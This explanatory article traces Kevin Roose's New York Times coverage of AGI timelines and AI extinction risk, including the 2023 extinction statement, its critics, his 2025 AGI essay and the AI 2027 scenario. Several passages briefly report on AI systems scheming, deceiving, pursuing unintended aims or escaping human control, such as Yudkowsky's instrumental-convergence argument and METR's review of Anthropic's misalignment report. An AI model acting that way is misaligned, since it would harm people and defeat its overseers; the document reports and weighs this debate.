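# Kevin Roose on AGI timelines and AI extinction risk: his New York Times writing, 2023 to 2026

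## The column and the May 2023 extinction statement

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) and the technology industry. He was a technology columnist at The New York Times for about a decade, and the paper described his column, The Shift, as covering "the intersection of technology, business and culture". Three of his pieces for the paper did much to bring two ideas from AI research circles to general readers: that machines with broadly human abilities might arrive within years, and that AI might kill everyone. The first, "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" (2023), was a news report on a warning from the heads of leading AI companies. The other two were a March 2025 essay, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.", and an April 2025 column on AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting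 nonprofit.

Roose had taken up the subject before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, he argued that the public had not noticed how fast AI was improving. His examples were DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that turns text into pictures; AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures; and the text generator GPT-3. He asked readers to pay closer attention, not to take a side between skeptics and optimists. He wrote that regulators should learn how the systems work, companies should describe them without softening the risks, and journalists, himself included, should give up their science-fiction shorthand. He added that he did not mean politicians should start "stoking fears of an A.I. apocalypse". Dave Karpf, a self-described skeptic, replied in his newsletter the same day that talk about AI had got "a little out of hand", though he granted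 that the breakthroughs in language models were real.

In February 2023 Roose talked for two hours with the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and it eventually urged him to leave his wife. He told The Ringer (2023) that he realised partway through this was "not going to be like a normal conversation". On his website, Roose credits the episode with starting a global debate about AI safety.

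Roose left the Times in 2026. Roush (2026) reported in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* that he joined the magazine as a contributing writer that September. The same year, he published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book based on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also co-hosts Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast about AI, with Casey Newton, his co-host on the earlier Times podcast Hard Fork. NPR (2026) announced its partnership with the two in September, and Roush reported that the podcast would launch on NPR in 2027.

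### Four terms

Roose uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean a single general-purpose system that can handle "almost all cognitive tasks" that people can. His May 2023 article used a less demanding definition, AI that can match or exceed human performance "at a wide variety of tasks". A system could meet that definition years before it met the other, so whether AGI has arrived can depend on which one is used.

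A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a short one puts AGI within a few years. Individual forecasters have changed their timelines considerably. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a 15% chance that AI able to replace, for instance, most white-collar knowledge jobs would arrive by 2036. Roose reported that by August 2022 she had raised that to 35%. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in May 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, could be only 20 years away. But NPR's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) quotes him as saying at about the same time that AI might outperform its creators in "maybe only five years", down from his earlier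 estimate of 30 to 50.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. *Existential risk* also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its future, for example by losing control to machines.

*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to rigorous reasoning, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The exact outcome differs between estimates, as Wikipedia's *P(doom)* notes, so the numbers are hard to compare. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets this beside Hinton's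 range of 10% to 20%, which is for human extinction. Because the two estimates cover different outcomes, Amodei's higher number doesn't necessarily mean he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

### The article of May 30, 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a 22-word statement. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", along with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported the same day that more than 350 people had signed it. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun,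 who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists and pandemic scientists as part of a "historic coalition".

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had kept the text short to unite people who shared a general worry about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or remedies. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. But the statement committed its signers to nothing, so the chief executives could sign it and go on building. Roose remarked that it was odd for people "furiously racing" to develop a technology to argue that it posed grave risks.

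Hendrycks also made a factual claim, which is the easiest part of the article to test later. He called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Roose wrote that the Center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

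Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a much more demanding letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others signed at first, and by the end of May it had more than 30,000 signatures. Few signatories came from the leading laboratories, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that none were executives of the major AI companies. Hinton refused to sign the March letter, arguing that if Americans stopped work, "people in China wouldn't". He signed the May statement, which did not call for a halt. Because the two documents called for different things, the change in signatories is weak evidence that anyone had become more worried.

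Roose's article is a news report that attributes both of its remarks about timing to other people and makes no forecast of his own. He wrote that "some believe" AI could cause society-wide disruption within a few years if nobody slows it down, and that others argued AGI "may not be far off". He added a caveat to the first claim, that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". The article probably did not run under The Shift's label. A copy on Open Philanthropy's website lacks the label, while the site's copy of the August 2022 column has it at the top. The 2023 copy is bare text and could have lost a label, but Roose also never refers to himself as "I" in that article, though he often does in the 2022 column.

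### Objections at the time, and the replies

Most critics complained that the statement distracted from harms AI was already causing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported the harms they listed: exploited labor, stolen data, biased algorithms and AI's consumption of energy and resources. In remarks collected in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that the elite sign letters about extinction because it would affect them too. Torres said marginalized people lose if AGI kills everyone, but also lose if money goes into preventing hypothetical catastrophes, because the harms they suffer now will continue to be ignored. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a company that builds language models, also disagreed with the signatories. He said in June 2023 that spending all our time debating extinction was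 "an absurd use of our time".

Hendrycks answered this objection on the day of the statement. He wrote that present harms such as bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. His reply shows that the two concerns are compatible, but it is a weaker answer to Torres, who was talking about budgets and attention, where one cause can lose to another even if the two are compatible.

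A more careful version came from a philosopher and two AI researchers, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They allowed that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but they disputed how high this risk should rank. "Global priorities", they wrote, should be the most important and most urgent problems, and in their view the history of technology shows that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. According to the summary on MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, they proposed lowering existential risk by building strong research communities that work on the better-understood risks of actual systems. How well this would work depends on whether the dangers of a superintelligent system are similar enough to present ones for the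 lessons to carry over, which the signatories who feared a sudden loss of control had reason to doubt.

Others suspected the signatories' motives. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, had written in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" served as marketing, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz pointed to the Center's opaque funding and wondered whether the campaign was connected with the companies' calls for regulation. Social media firms had previously asked for rules and then gained a say in how legislators wrote them. Altman did want rules, including government licences for makers of the largest models. A self-interested warning can still be correct, and the suspicion fits Altman better than it fits Hinton, who had left Google in May to speak freely, or Bengio, a university professor.

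A harder problem, which Roose had noted in the article, was that the statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, respected many of the signatories but could not see how it would happen, and he titled his letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* That July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and Sridhar compared the idea to a familiar Hollywood plot in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. The Center did sort AI's dangers into eight categories, from AI-designed chemical weapons to minds that evolve beyond human control, but skeptics were asking how any of these would lead to human extinction, and the list did not give those steps.

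### Roose's later coverage

Roose returned to the subject on December 6, 2023 with a column on p(doom), "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". He wrote that the term had started as an inside joke among researchers and become a common icebreaker in the technology industry. Valuetainment summarised the estimates as about 20% for Bengio, as high as 50% for Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, and zero for Aaron Levie of the software company Box, who was more afraid of premature regulation. Roose was wary of the numbers and compared p(doom) to "a kind of Rorschach test" that reveals more about a person's faith in human beings than about AI.

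Roose's fullest treatment of the extinction argument is a profile of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for some 20 years. Currier (2025) lists its Times headline, "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", and its date, September 12, 2025. The text, available as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, describes how AI could cause extinction, which the 2023 article did not. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not become kinder as it becomes more capable. He calls this orthogonality. He also holds that a powerful system pursuing almost any goal could adopt strategies that harm people, which he calls instrumental convergence. The standard example is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible, which destroys humanity to get raw materials. An "intelligence explosion", a sudden leap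 in capability, could leave no time to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky is arguing from general principles, and when Roose asked whether progress in reading the inner workings of AI models had changed his mind, he said it had no more bearing than recent physics has on whether rocks fall off cliffs.

Roose was not persuaded by the more extreme parts. He put his own p(doom) "somewhere between 5% and 10%", called the figure vibes-based, and described himself as a tame moderate compared with Yudkowsky, who gave 99.5% at their first meeting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, had given 70%. Roose did not think trying to give AI systems human values was a lost cause, and he worried less about a machine takeover than about "the more mundane ways AI could steer us toward disaster". He also predicted that there was "essentially no chance" of stopping AI development through international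 treaties and strict controls on chips. No such treaty existed by December 2026.

### What can be checked

Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence against the 2023 warning. Suppose the risk of extinction were 10% per decade, spread evenly over the years. The chance of surviving the three and a half years from May 2023 to December 2026 would still be about 96%. Someone who initially considered that level of risk and no risk equally likely should now put the probability of the risk at 49%, down from 50%. The change should be even smaller if the danger begins only once superintelligence exists.

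Hendrycks's claim that the worry was common among people in AI has held up well. The signatures alone could not prove it, because the 350 people who chose to sign were not a representative sample of the profession. Surveys are better evidence. In one that Currier quoted via a review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. The gap does not show that reflection raises the estimate, because people who already take a risk seriously are more likely to spend time thinking about it, but neither figure is a fringe view. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds at more than 10% within a decade. He was backing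 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew over 110 million views. Axios described an online panic among people who had just found out that researchers calculate such odds, more than three years after Roose reported the statement in the Times. The idea had spread much faster through the industry than through the public. Even in the industry it was never a consensus, as LeCun did not sign and Gomez was scornful.

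Governments had begun to mention extinction risk before the statement came out. Lazar and colleagues noted that 10 Downing Street had invoked it and that a White House strategy document referred to it. By late 2026 politicians were openly arguing about it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. On September 14 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, though by early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails". That month *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within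 a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

This is considerable support for an idea that Hendrycks thought people had wrongly dismissed as the belief of a few. It still falls well short of what the signatories asked for. Nuclear weapons are subject to treaties and inspections, but in AI's fourth year as a proposed global priority, the Secretary-General was only requesting a framework.

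The closest thing to a direct check on the danger covers only present systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims their makers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. If METR is right,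 the reassurance weakens as the models improve, and the signatories of the 2023 statement were worried about models much more capable than these.

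## The March 2025 essay and its argument

In the 2023 article, Roose attributed every remark about timing to somebody else. On March 14, 2025, he made his own forecast in the essay "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." The essay opens with eight statements that begin "I believe". Some describe the present, some are predictions, and one is advice. The Oman Observer published the full text as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

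| What Roose said he believed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI systems have started to surpass humans in several fields, such as math, coding and medical diagnosis, and are improving daily | Present |
| One or more companies will claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, possibly in 2025 | Prediction |
| People will argue over whether it is "real" AGI, but this mostly won't matter, because humans really will be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence | Prediction |
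| Over the next decade powerful AI will generate trillions of dollars and tilt political and military power toward the nations that control it | Prediction |
| Most people and institutions are unprepared even for existing AI, and no level of government has a realistic plan | Present |
| Hardened skeptics are wrong and give people a false sense of security | Present |
| AGI's arrival raises economic, political and technological questions that nobody can yet answer | Present |
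| The right time to start preparing is now | Advice |

Roose's dated prediction is that a company will announce AGI, which it could do without having it and might have good reasons to do. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, notes that AI companies had promised AGI within a few years and that their valuations may partly rest on those promises.

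Later in the essay, Roose wrote that people should start preparing even if AGI came a decade later than he expected, "in 2036, rather than 2026". Taken literally, this means he expected AGI itself, and not just a claim of it, in 2026. He was therefore predicting a machine that could do almost all human cognitive tasks within 22 months. He may have chosen the year loosely, to make a neat contrast, and he had just said that he could be wrong about timelines.

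### Alarmed insiders

Roose's first argument is that the people closest to AI tend to be the most worried about how fast it is improving. He found this unusual because, when he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps could cause chaos in society. By 2025, the leading AI companies were studying whether their models could scheme and deceive.

Roose quoted three chief executives. Altman had written that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Hassabis had said that AGI was probably "three to five years away". Amodei, who dislikes the term "AGI", had told him in February that the world was a year or two from having a very large number of AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything".

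These statements all support a short timeline, but only Amodei's supports 2026. Altman gave no date, and Hassabis's range was 2028 to 2030. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a CNBC article, published three days after the essay, that reported Hassabis as saying five to ten years. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, told Roose that short timelines had become "a near-consensus", but he meant AGI this decade. Roose's date was close to Amodei's and earlier than those of most of the other people he cited.

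Roose granted that executives profit from hype and might exaggerate, but he replied that independent experts were saying similar things. He named Hinton, Bengio and Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden administration's top AI adviser, and mentioned economists, mathematicians and national security officials without naming them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the worry is only a sales pitch, but it gives weaker support for the predicted dates of AGI. Roose trusted insiders partly because they see systems that the public does not, and most independent experts lack that access. Officials may also have got their forecasts from the companies, in which case their agreement adds little. The Times columnist Ezra Klein, who interviewed Buchanan that month, said that people from both the laboratories and government kept telling him AGI was about to happen.

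Roose's one sentence on the other side, "some experts doubt that AGI is imminent", understated the disagreement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, the question covered only one route to AGI, and a researcher who doubted that route could still expect a new method to work soon. Roose also did not need a majority of experts to agree with him, because he was arguing that enough credible people thought AGI might be near for the possibility to be taken seriously.

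### Improving models

Roose's second argument is that the systems were improving. He recalled that in 2022 the leading models struggled with basic arithmetic and often "hallucinated", or made up facts. By early 2025, specialized models were getting medal-level scores on International Math Olympiad problems, and researchers had to write harder tests to measure the general-purpose models. He attributed some of the improvement to scale, since larger models trained on more data tend to do better, and some to a new kind of system called a *reasoning model*.

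A language model writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. An ordinary chatbot starts its answer at once, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers train it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This makes whatever the model did in those attempts more likely next time. Researchers had used the same technique to build programs that play the board game Go better than any human. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its o1 model learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the first one failed. The model's accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. OpenAI plotted accuracy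 against the computing power used for each on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains came from multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

Roose illustrated the jump with the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, he wrote, the standard model GPT-4o scored 9% and o1 scored 74%. These figures match the appendix to OpenAI's report, which gives 9.3% and 74.4% for a single attempt at each problem. The main text gives GPT-4o 12%, but by either figure o1 solved at least six times as many problems. The comparison favors o1 a little, because OpenAI tested it with the maximum thinking time. The version OpenAI released to the public in September 2024, o1-preview, scored 45%.

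The gain also appeared outside OpenAI's own tests, but unevenly. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reported that o1-preview solved every text-based reasoning puzzle the newsletter had used in earlier articles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* described only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and contest math is nearly ideal for that. Progress on the AIME is therefore a poor guide to how quickly models will improve at work that has no answer key. This was still in dispute more than a year later, when Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who follows AGI forecasts, counted the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in the field.

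Roose's other main example was programming. Jared Friedman, a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had said that a quarter of its current startups were using AI to write nearly all their code. "Now 95% of it is built by an AI", he said of their products. Friedman has a stake in those startups, and his figure doesn't measure how much of the work AI does, since somebody still has to decide what to build and check that it runs. This fits what software engineers told Roose, which was that AI did most of the actual coding and that their job was increasingly to supervise it.

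Twelve days before the essay came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, attacked an earlier column by Roose. In that column Roose, who had never written a line of code, used AI to build small apps, including one that suggests a lunch from a photo of the fridge. In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, Marcus found that code for the same idea was already on the web, so the system might have been reproducing existing code. He added that the first 80% of a solution is often easy and the last 20% extremely hard, as with driverless cars, and that an amateur can't repair code he doesn't understand. He expected errors in automatically written code to persist for decades.

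One reply to Marcus is that his examples of what AI cannot do have dated quickly. Benjamin Todd reviewed the record in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, published a month before Roose's essay. In 2020 Marcus listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could soon do most of them. He then wrote 15 problems for GPT-3, and GPT-4 got most of those right. This record is a reason to distrust any particular list of failures, but it doesn't settle Marcus's general question of whether success on familiar problems carries over to new ones. Roose's fridge app was a poor test of that.

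Roose concluded that nobody who regularly used these tools for serious work could plausibly think they had hit a plateau. The evidence supports this for early 2025. Predicting AGI in 2026 also requires assuming that improvement would continue at least as fast and extend to nearly every kind of mental work. Roose acknowledged that shortages of energy or chips, or the need for further breakthroughs, might prevent this.

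### Preparing too early

Roose's third argument is meant to hold even if his timeline is wrong. He wrote that most of the advice he had heard on preparing for AGI consisted of things worth doing anyway: modernizing energy infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, speeding up approval of AI-designed drugs, regulating the most serious AI harms, and teaching AI literacy. A country that started in 2025 would benefit from a better power grid and safer computers even if AGI didn't come until 2036, while a country that waited would have neither if it came in 2026. He compared waiting to what happened with social media, when people recognized the risks only after the companies had become too big to change.

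The reasoning is sound for measures that pay for themselves, but those are worth taking almost regardless of AGI. It is weaker when a measure's value depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose a measure costs one unit a year from 2025 and saves five units when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2026, the measure has cost one unit and saved five. If AGI arrives in 2036, it has cost eleven units to save five, and starting in 2032 would have cost only four. Waiting is also risky, because a government might get no warning, or might need ten years to build what it wants. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are slow to build and useful in any event, and weakest for expensive ones that a government could set up quickly.

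Roose's recommendation to put children's social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills" does have this problem, because it is sound only if those skills soon become obsolete. Marcus feared that parents would read Roose and steer their children away from programming, leaving the United States short of programmers. He recalled that Hinton had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, and noted that nine years later parts of the world were short of them.

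Larger policies depend even more on when AGI arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan gave as examples a "Manhattan Project for AGI" and export controls on chips, which they thought could extend America's lead over China by a few months at most. Those months would matter a great deal if AGI were close and its effects sudden, but little if the effects took decades. The AI Now Institute described a similar danger in talk of dismantling government and rebuilding it for AGI, which would be hard to undo if AGI came late.

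Even so, Roose's basic advice had support from a critic. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to Newton in an earlier dispute, Marcus agreed that society should prepare now, although he thought he was probably right that returns from larger models were diminishing.

### The critics who accept that AI works

Roose directed his essay at "hardened" skeptics, who call AI progress smoke and mirrors and AGI a delusional fantasy. They are the easiest opponents to answer. The podcast episode *The AI Skeptics* (2026) divides critics of the race to AGI into three camps. Ed Zitron represents the camp Roose described, which holds that AI is a grift. Marcus thinks language models are the wrong path to AGI, and Narayanan thinks AI is powerful but will be adopted slowly. Marcus does not dismiss AGI itself. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress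 rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he described language models that way in December 2025.

Narayanan's camp poses the most serious challenge to Roose, because its argument holds even if the models keep improving. In the long paper "AI as Normal Technology", and again in their essay on milestones, Kapoor and Narayanan separate what a system can do from its effects on the world. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change the economy, because businesses had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize, and governments had to write new rules. They expect the same of AI. They also separate capability from power, because people choose whether to let a system act without oversight, however capable it is. They conclude that an AGI announcement would be "not an actionable event". They allow that a more competent version of o3, the OpenAI model released that spring,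 might count as AGI by some definitions and still fail badly at many real tasks.

Roose had also written that arguments over "real" AGI would mostly not matter. He thought the definitions distracted from a great change already under way, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan thought that reaching AGI would not change much by itself.

Roose and Newton discussed the paper on their podcast, Hard Fork, in the episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology? + HatGPT*. Ajeya Cotra gave the most direct reply to its thesis in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan told her that AI must often learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which limits its speed. Cotra asked what would happen if models became better at transferring skills from areas where data is easy to collect. Each business would then have less to teach them, and adoption could go much faster. Kapoor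 and Narayanan also accept that they might be wrong because AI could speed up AI research without limit, and they want early-warning systems for that. Roose discussed this possibility a month later, in his column on AI 2027.

The AI Now Institute objects to how the idea of AGI benefits AI companies. It argues that AGI is so abstract and so powerful that it becomes "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate impact of data centers by arguing that people would not solve climate change on their own, but AGI might. The institute says the promise of AGI also attracts investment, gives governments an excuse not to regulate existing AI, and makes engineers the experts on fields such as nursing and teaching. It cites Roose's essay for the industry's promise that big advances are "just around the corner", a phrase he used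 to summarize what engineers told him.

As with the 2023 statement, the companies' interest in the idea does not make it wrong. Roose also said that some technology leaders feared talk of AGI would lead to too much regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk simply protects them. But the institute shows that believing in imminent AGI causes harm before anybody knows whether the belief is true. Roose, who called overpreparing the smaller risk, barely considered that harm.

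*Large Language Muddle*, published in the literary magazine n+1 in autumn 2025, made a related argument about essayists, mostly in The New Yorker, who try a chatbot, are impressed, and resign themselves to a world full of machine writing. It did not mention Roose, but his essay resembles theirs in some ways, including the admission that he "used to scoff". Resignation, the n+1 editors wrote in the text that Truthdig republished, fits the industry's story that AI is inevitable: "When we give in, we join the sales force." Adoption depends partly on people's choices, so a persuasive forecast of it can help to bring it about. Hollywood's writers had shown that refusal could work, winning a contract in 2023 under which studios cannot replace them with AI or make them use it. Roose could answer that he wanted people to pay attention so that they could shape the technology. His view of the technology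 itself held up better than the editors', because they predicted that its improvement would stall, and in the following year it did not.

### Whose word he took

The most direct response to the essay came from Max Read, a journalist who writes a technology newsletter, in the CJR interview *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means* (2025). Read objected that AGI has no accepted definition that anyone can measure, though he did not deny that AI was powerful. He argued that reporters should keep some distance from the industry's way of talking, and that a journalist who says AGI is coming becomes "part of the industry". He also said that talk of imminent AGI benefits AI companies. It helps them raise money, and OpenAI's contract at the time let it end its relationship with Microsoft once its board declared that it had achieved AGI.

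Some people who take advanced AI seriously have come to agree with Roose about the term AGI. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner argued in 2026 for naming specific milestones instead, such as the full automation of AI research. Roose defined AGI, but his phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" leaves a lot of room for argument, as he predicted. That makes his broader claim hard to refute, and only his forecast that a company would announce AGI is easy to check.

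Read also wanted an explanation of why the promises made about AI would come true when those made about cryptocurrency had not. Roose's second argument contains a fair answer, which is that 400 million people a week were using ChatGPT and the models were getting measurably better at work people already paid others to do.

Marcus was blunter, writing that Roose's columns came across as "marketing for AI companies" and that in a recent interview Roose and Newton had done more to channel Amodei than to challenge him. The essay gives the charge some support. Of the six people Roose quoted by name, three run AI companies, one had recently left OpenAI, one is a partner at a firm that backs startups, and one is Klein, his colleague. He quoted no skeptics, although Marcus and Narayanan were easy to find. Readers couldn't tell from the essay how strong the opposing case was, though the omission doesn't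 make the test scores wrong.

Roose disclosed in parentheses that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over its news content, and that both companies denied the claims. The lawsuit gives the Times a reason to be hostile to OpenAI, so it can hardly explain coverage that critics found too friendly. The disclosure also doesn't answer Read and Marcus, who objected to Roose's sources and vocabulary, not to the paper's finances.

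Four months later, for Hard Fork's *Trump Fights 'Woke' A.I. + We Hear Out Our Critics* (2025), he and Newton asked Read, Brian Merchant, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two others whether the show hyped AI too much. Merchant wrote in *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against* that he had been urging them to have more critics on. Roose joked that he would agree only if he could brand Merchant with the words "FEEL THE AGI".

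## The April 2025 column on AI 2027 and the forecast's record since

AI 2027, the scenario Roose wrote about in April 2025, is based on the idea that AI could speed up AI research. His column, available in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, profiles two forecasters in a small Berkeley office and summarizes what they expected. He left most of the predicting to them and gave his own view only at the end.

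Daniel Kokotajlo led the project. He had worked on governance at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to AGI might unfold, and he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland, an AI researcher, had an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean also worked on the research, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned the result into a story.

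Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would follow, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The finished story splits in late 2027, which Roose gave as its end point. In one ending the companies keep racing, and in the other they slow down and humans stay in control.

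Kokotajlo had some reason to trust the method. In August 2021 he published a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. He and his co-authors acknowledge that it also got many things wrong. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are worth making even when each is unlikely. A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to judge its pace and its main mechanism.

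### Four milestones and a feedback loop

Kokotajlo wrote "SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI" on a whiteboard for Roose and gave him a rough date for each step. AI 2027 gives more precise dates.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date given to Roose | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Early 2027 | March 2027 |
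| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | Mid-2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | Late 2027 or early 2028 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | A "short hop" later | December 2027, if the companies keep racing |

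The dates are so close together because each system helps build the next. Lifland said on the Lawfare podcast that the first step, an AI that matched the best human coder but worked much faster and more cheaply, would make research considerably more productive. The scenario traces this process at OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American laboratories. It expresses AI's help as a multiplier on the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

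Agent-1, a capable coder that needs close management, produces that 1.5 multiplier in early 2026. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and OpenBrain's researchers become managers of AI teams. In March Agent-3 reaches the superhuman coder milestone. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still need scarce computing power and humans still have better *research taste*, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain then uses its coding labor to build training exercises for research taste and Agent-3's other weak skills, and by June the multiplier is 10. In September Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, raises it to about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week.

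To date each milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long humans alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then divides that time by a multiplier for AI's help. If humans alone needed five years, a multiplier of 10 would cut that to six months, but a multiplier of 2 only to two and a half years. The rush of milestones in late 2027 therefore depends on the multiplier rising quickly.

### How Roose presented it

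Roose told readers that the predictions sounded fantastical because they were. He wrote that the AI tools of 2025 could do nothing remotely like what the forecast described and could "barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck". AI 2027 also expected agents to be limited at that stage, and its entry for mid-2025 has companies advertising them with the same errand and struggling to attract users.

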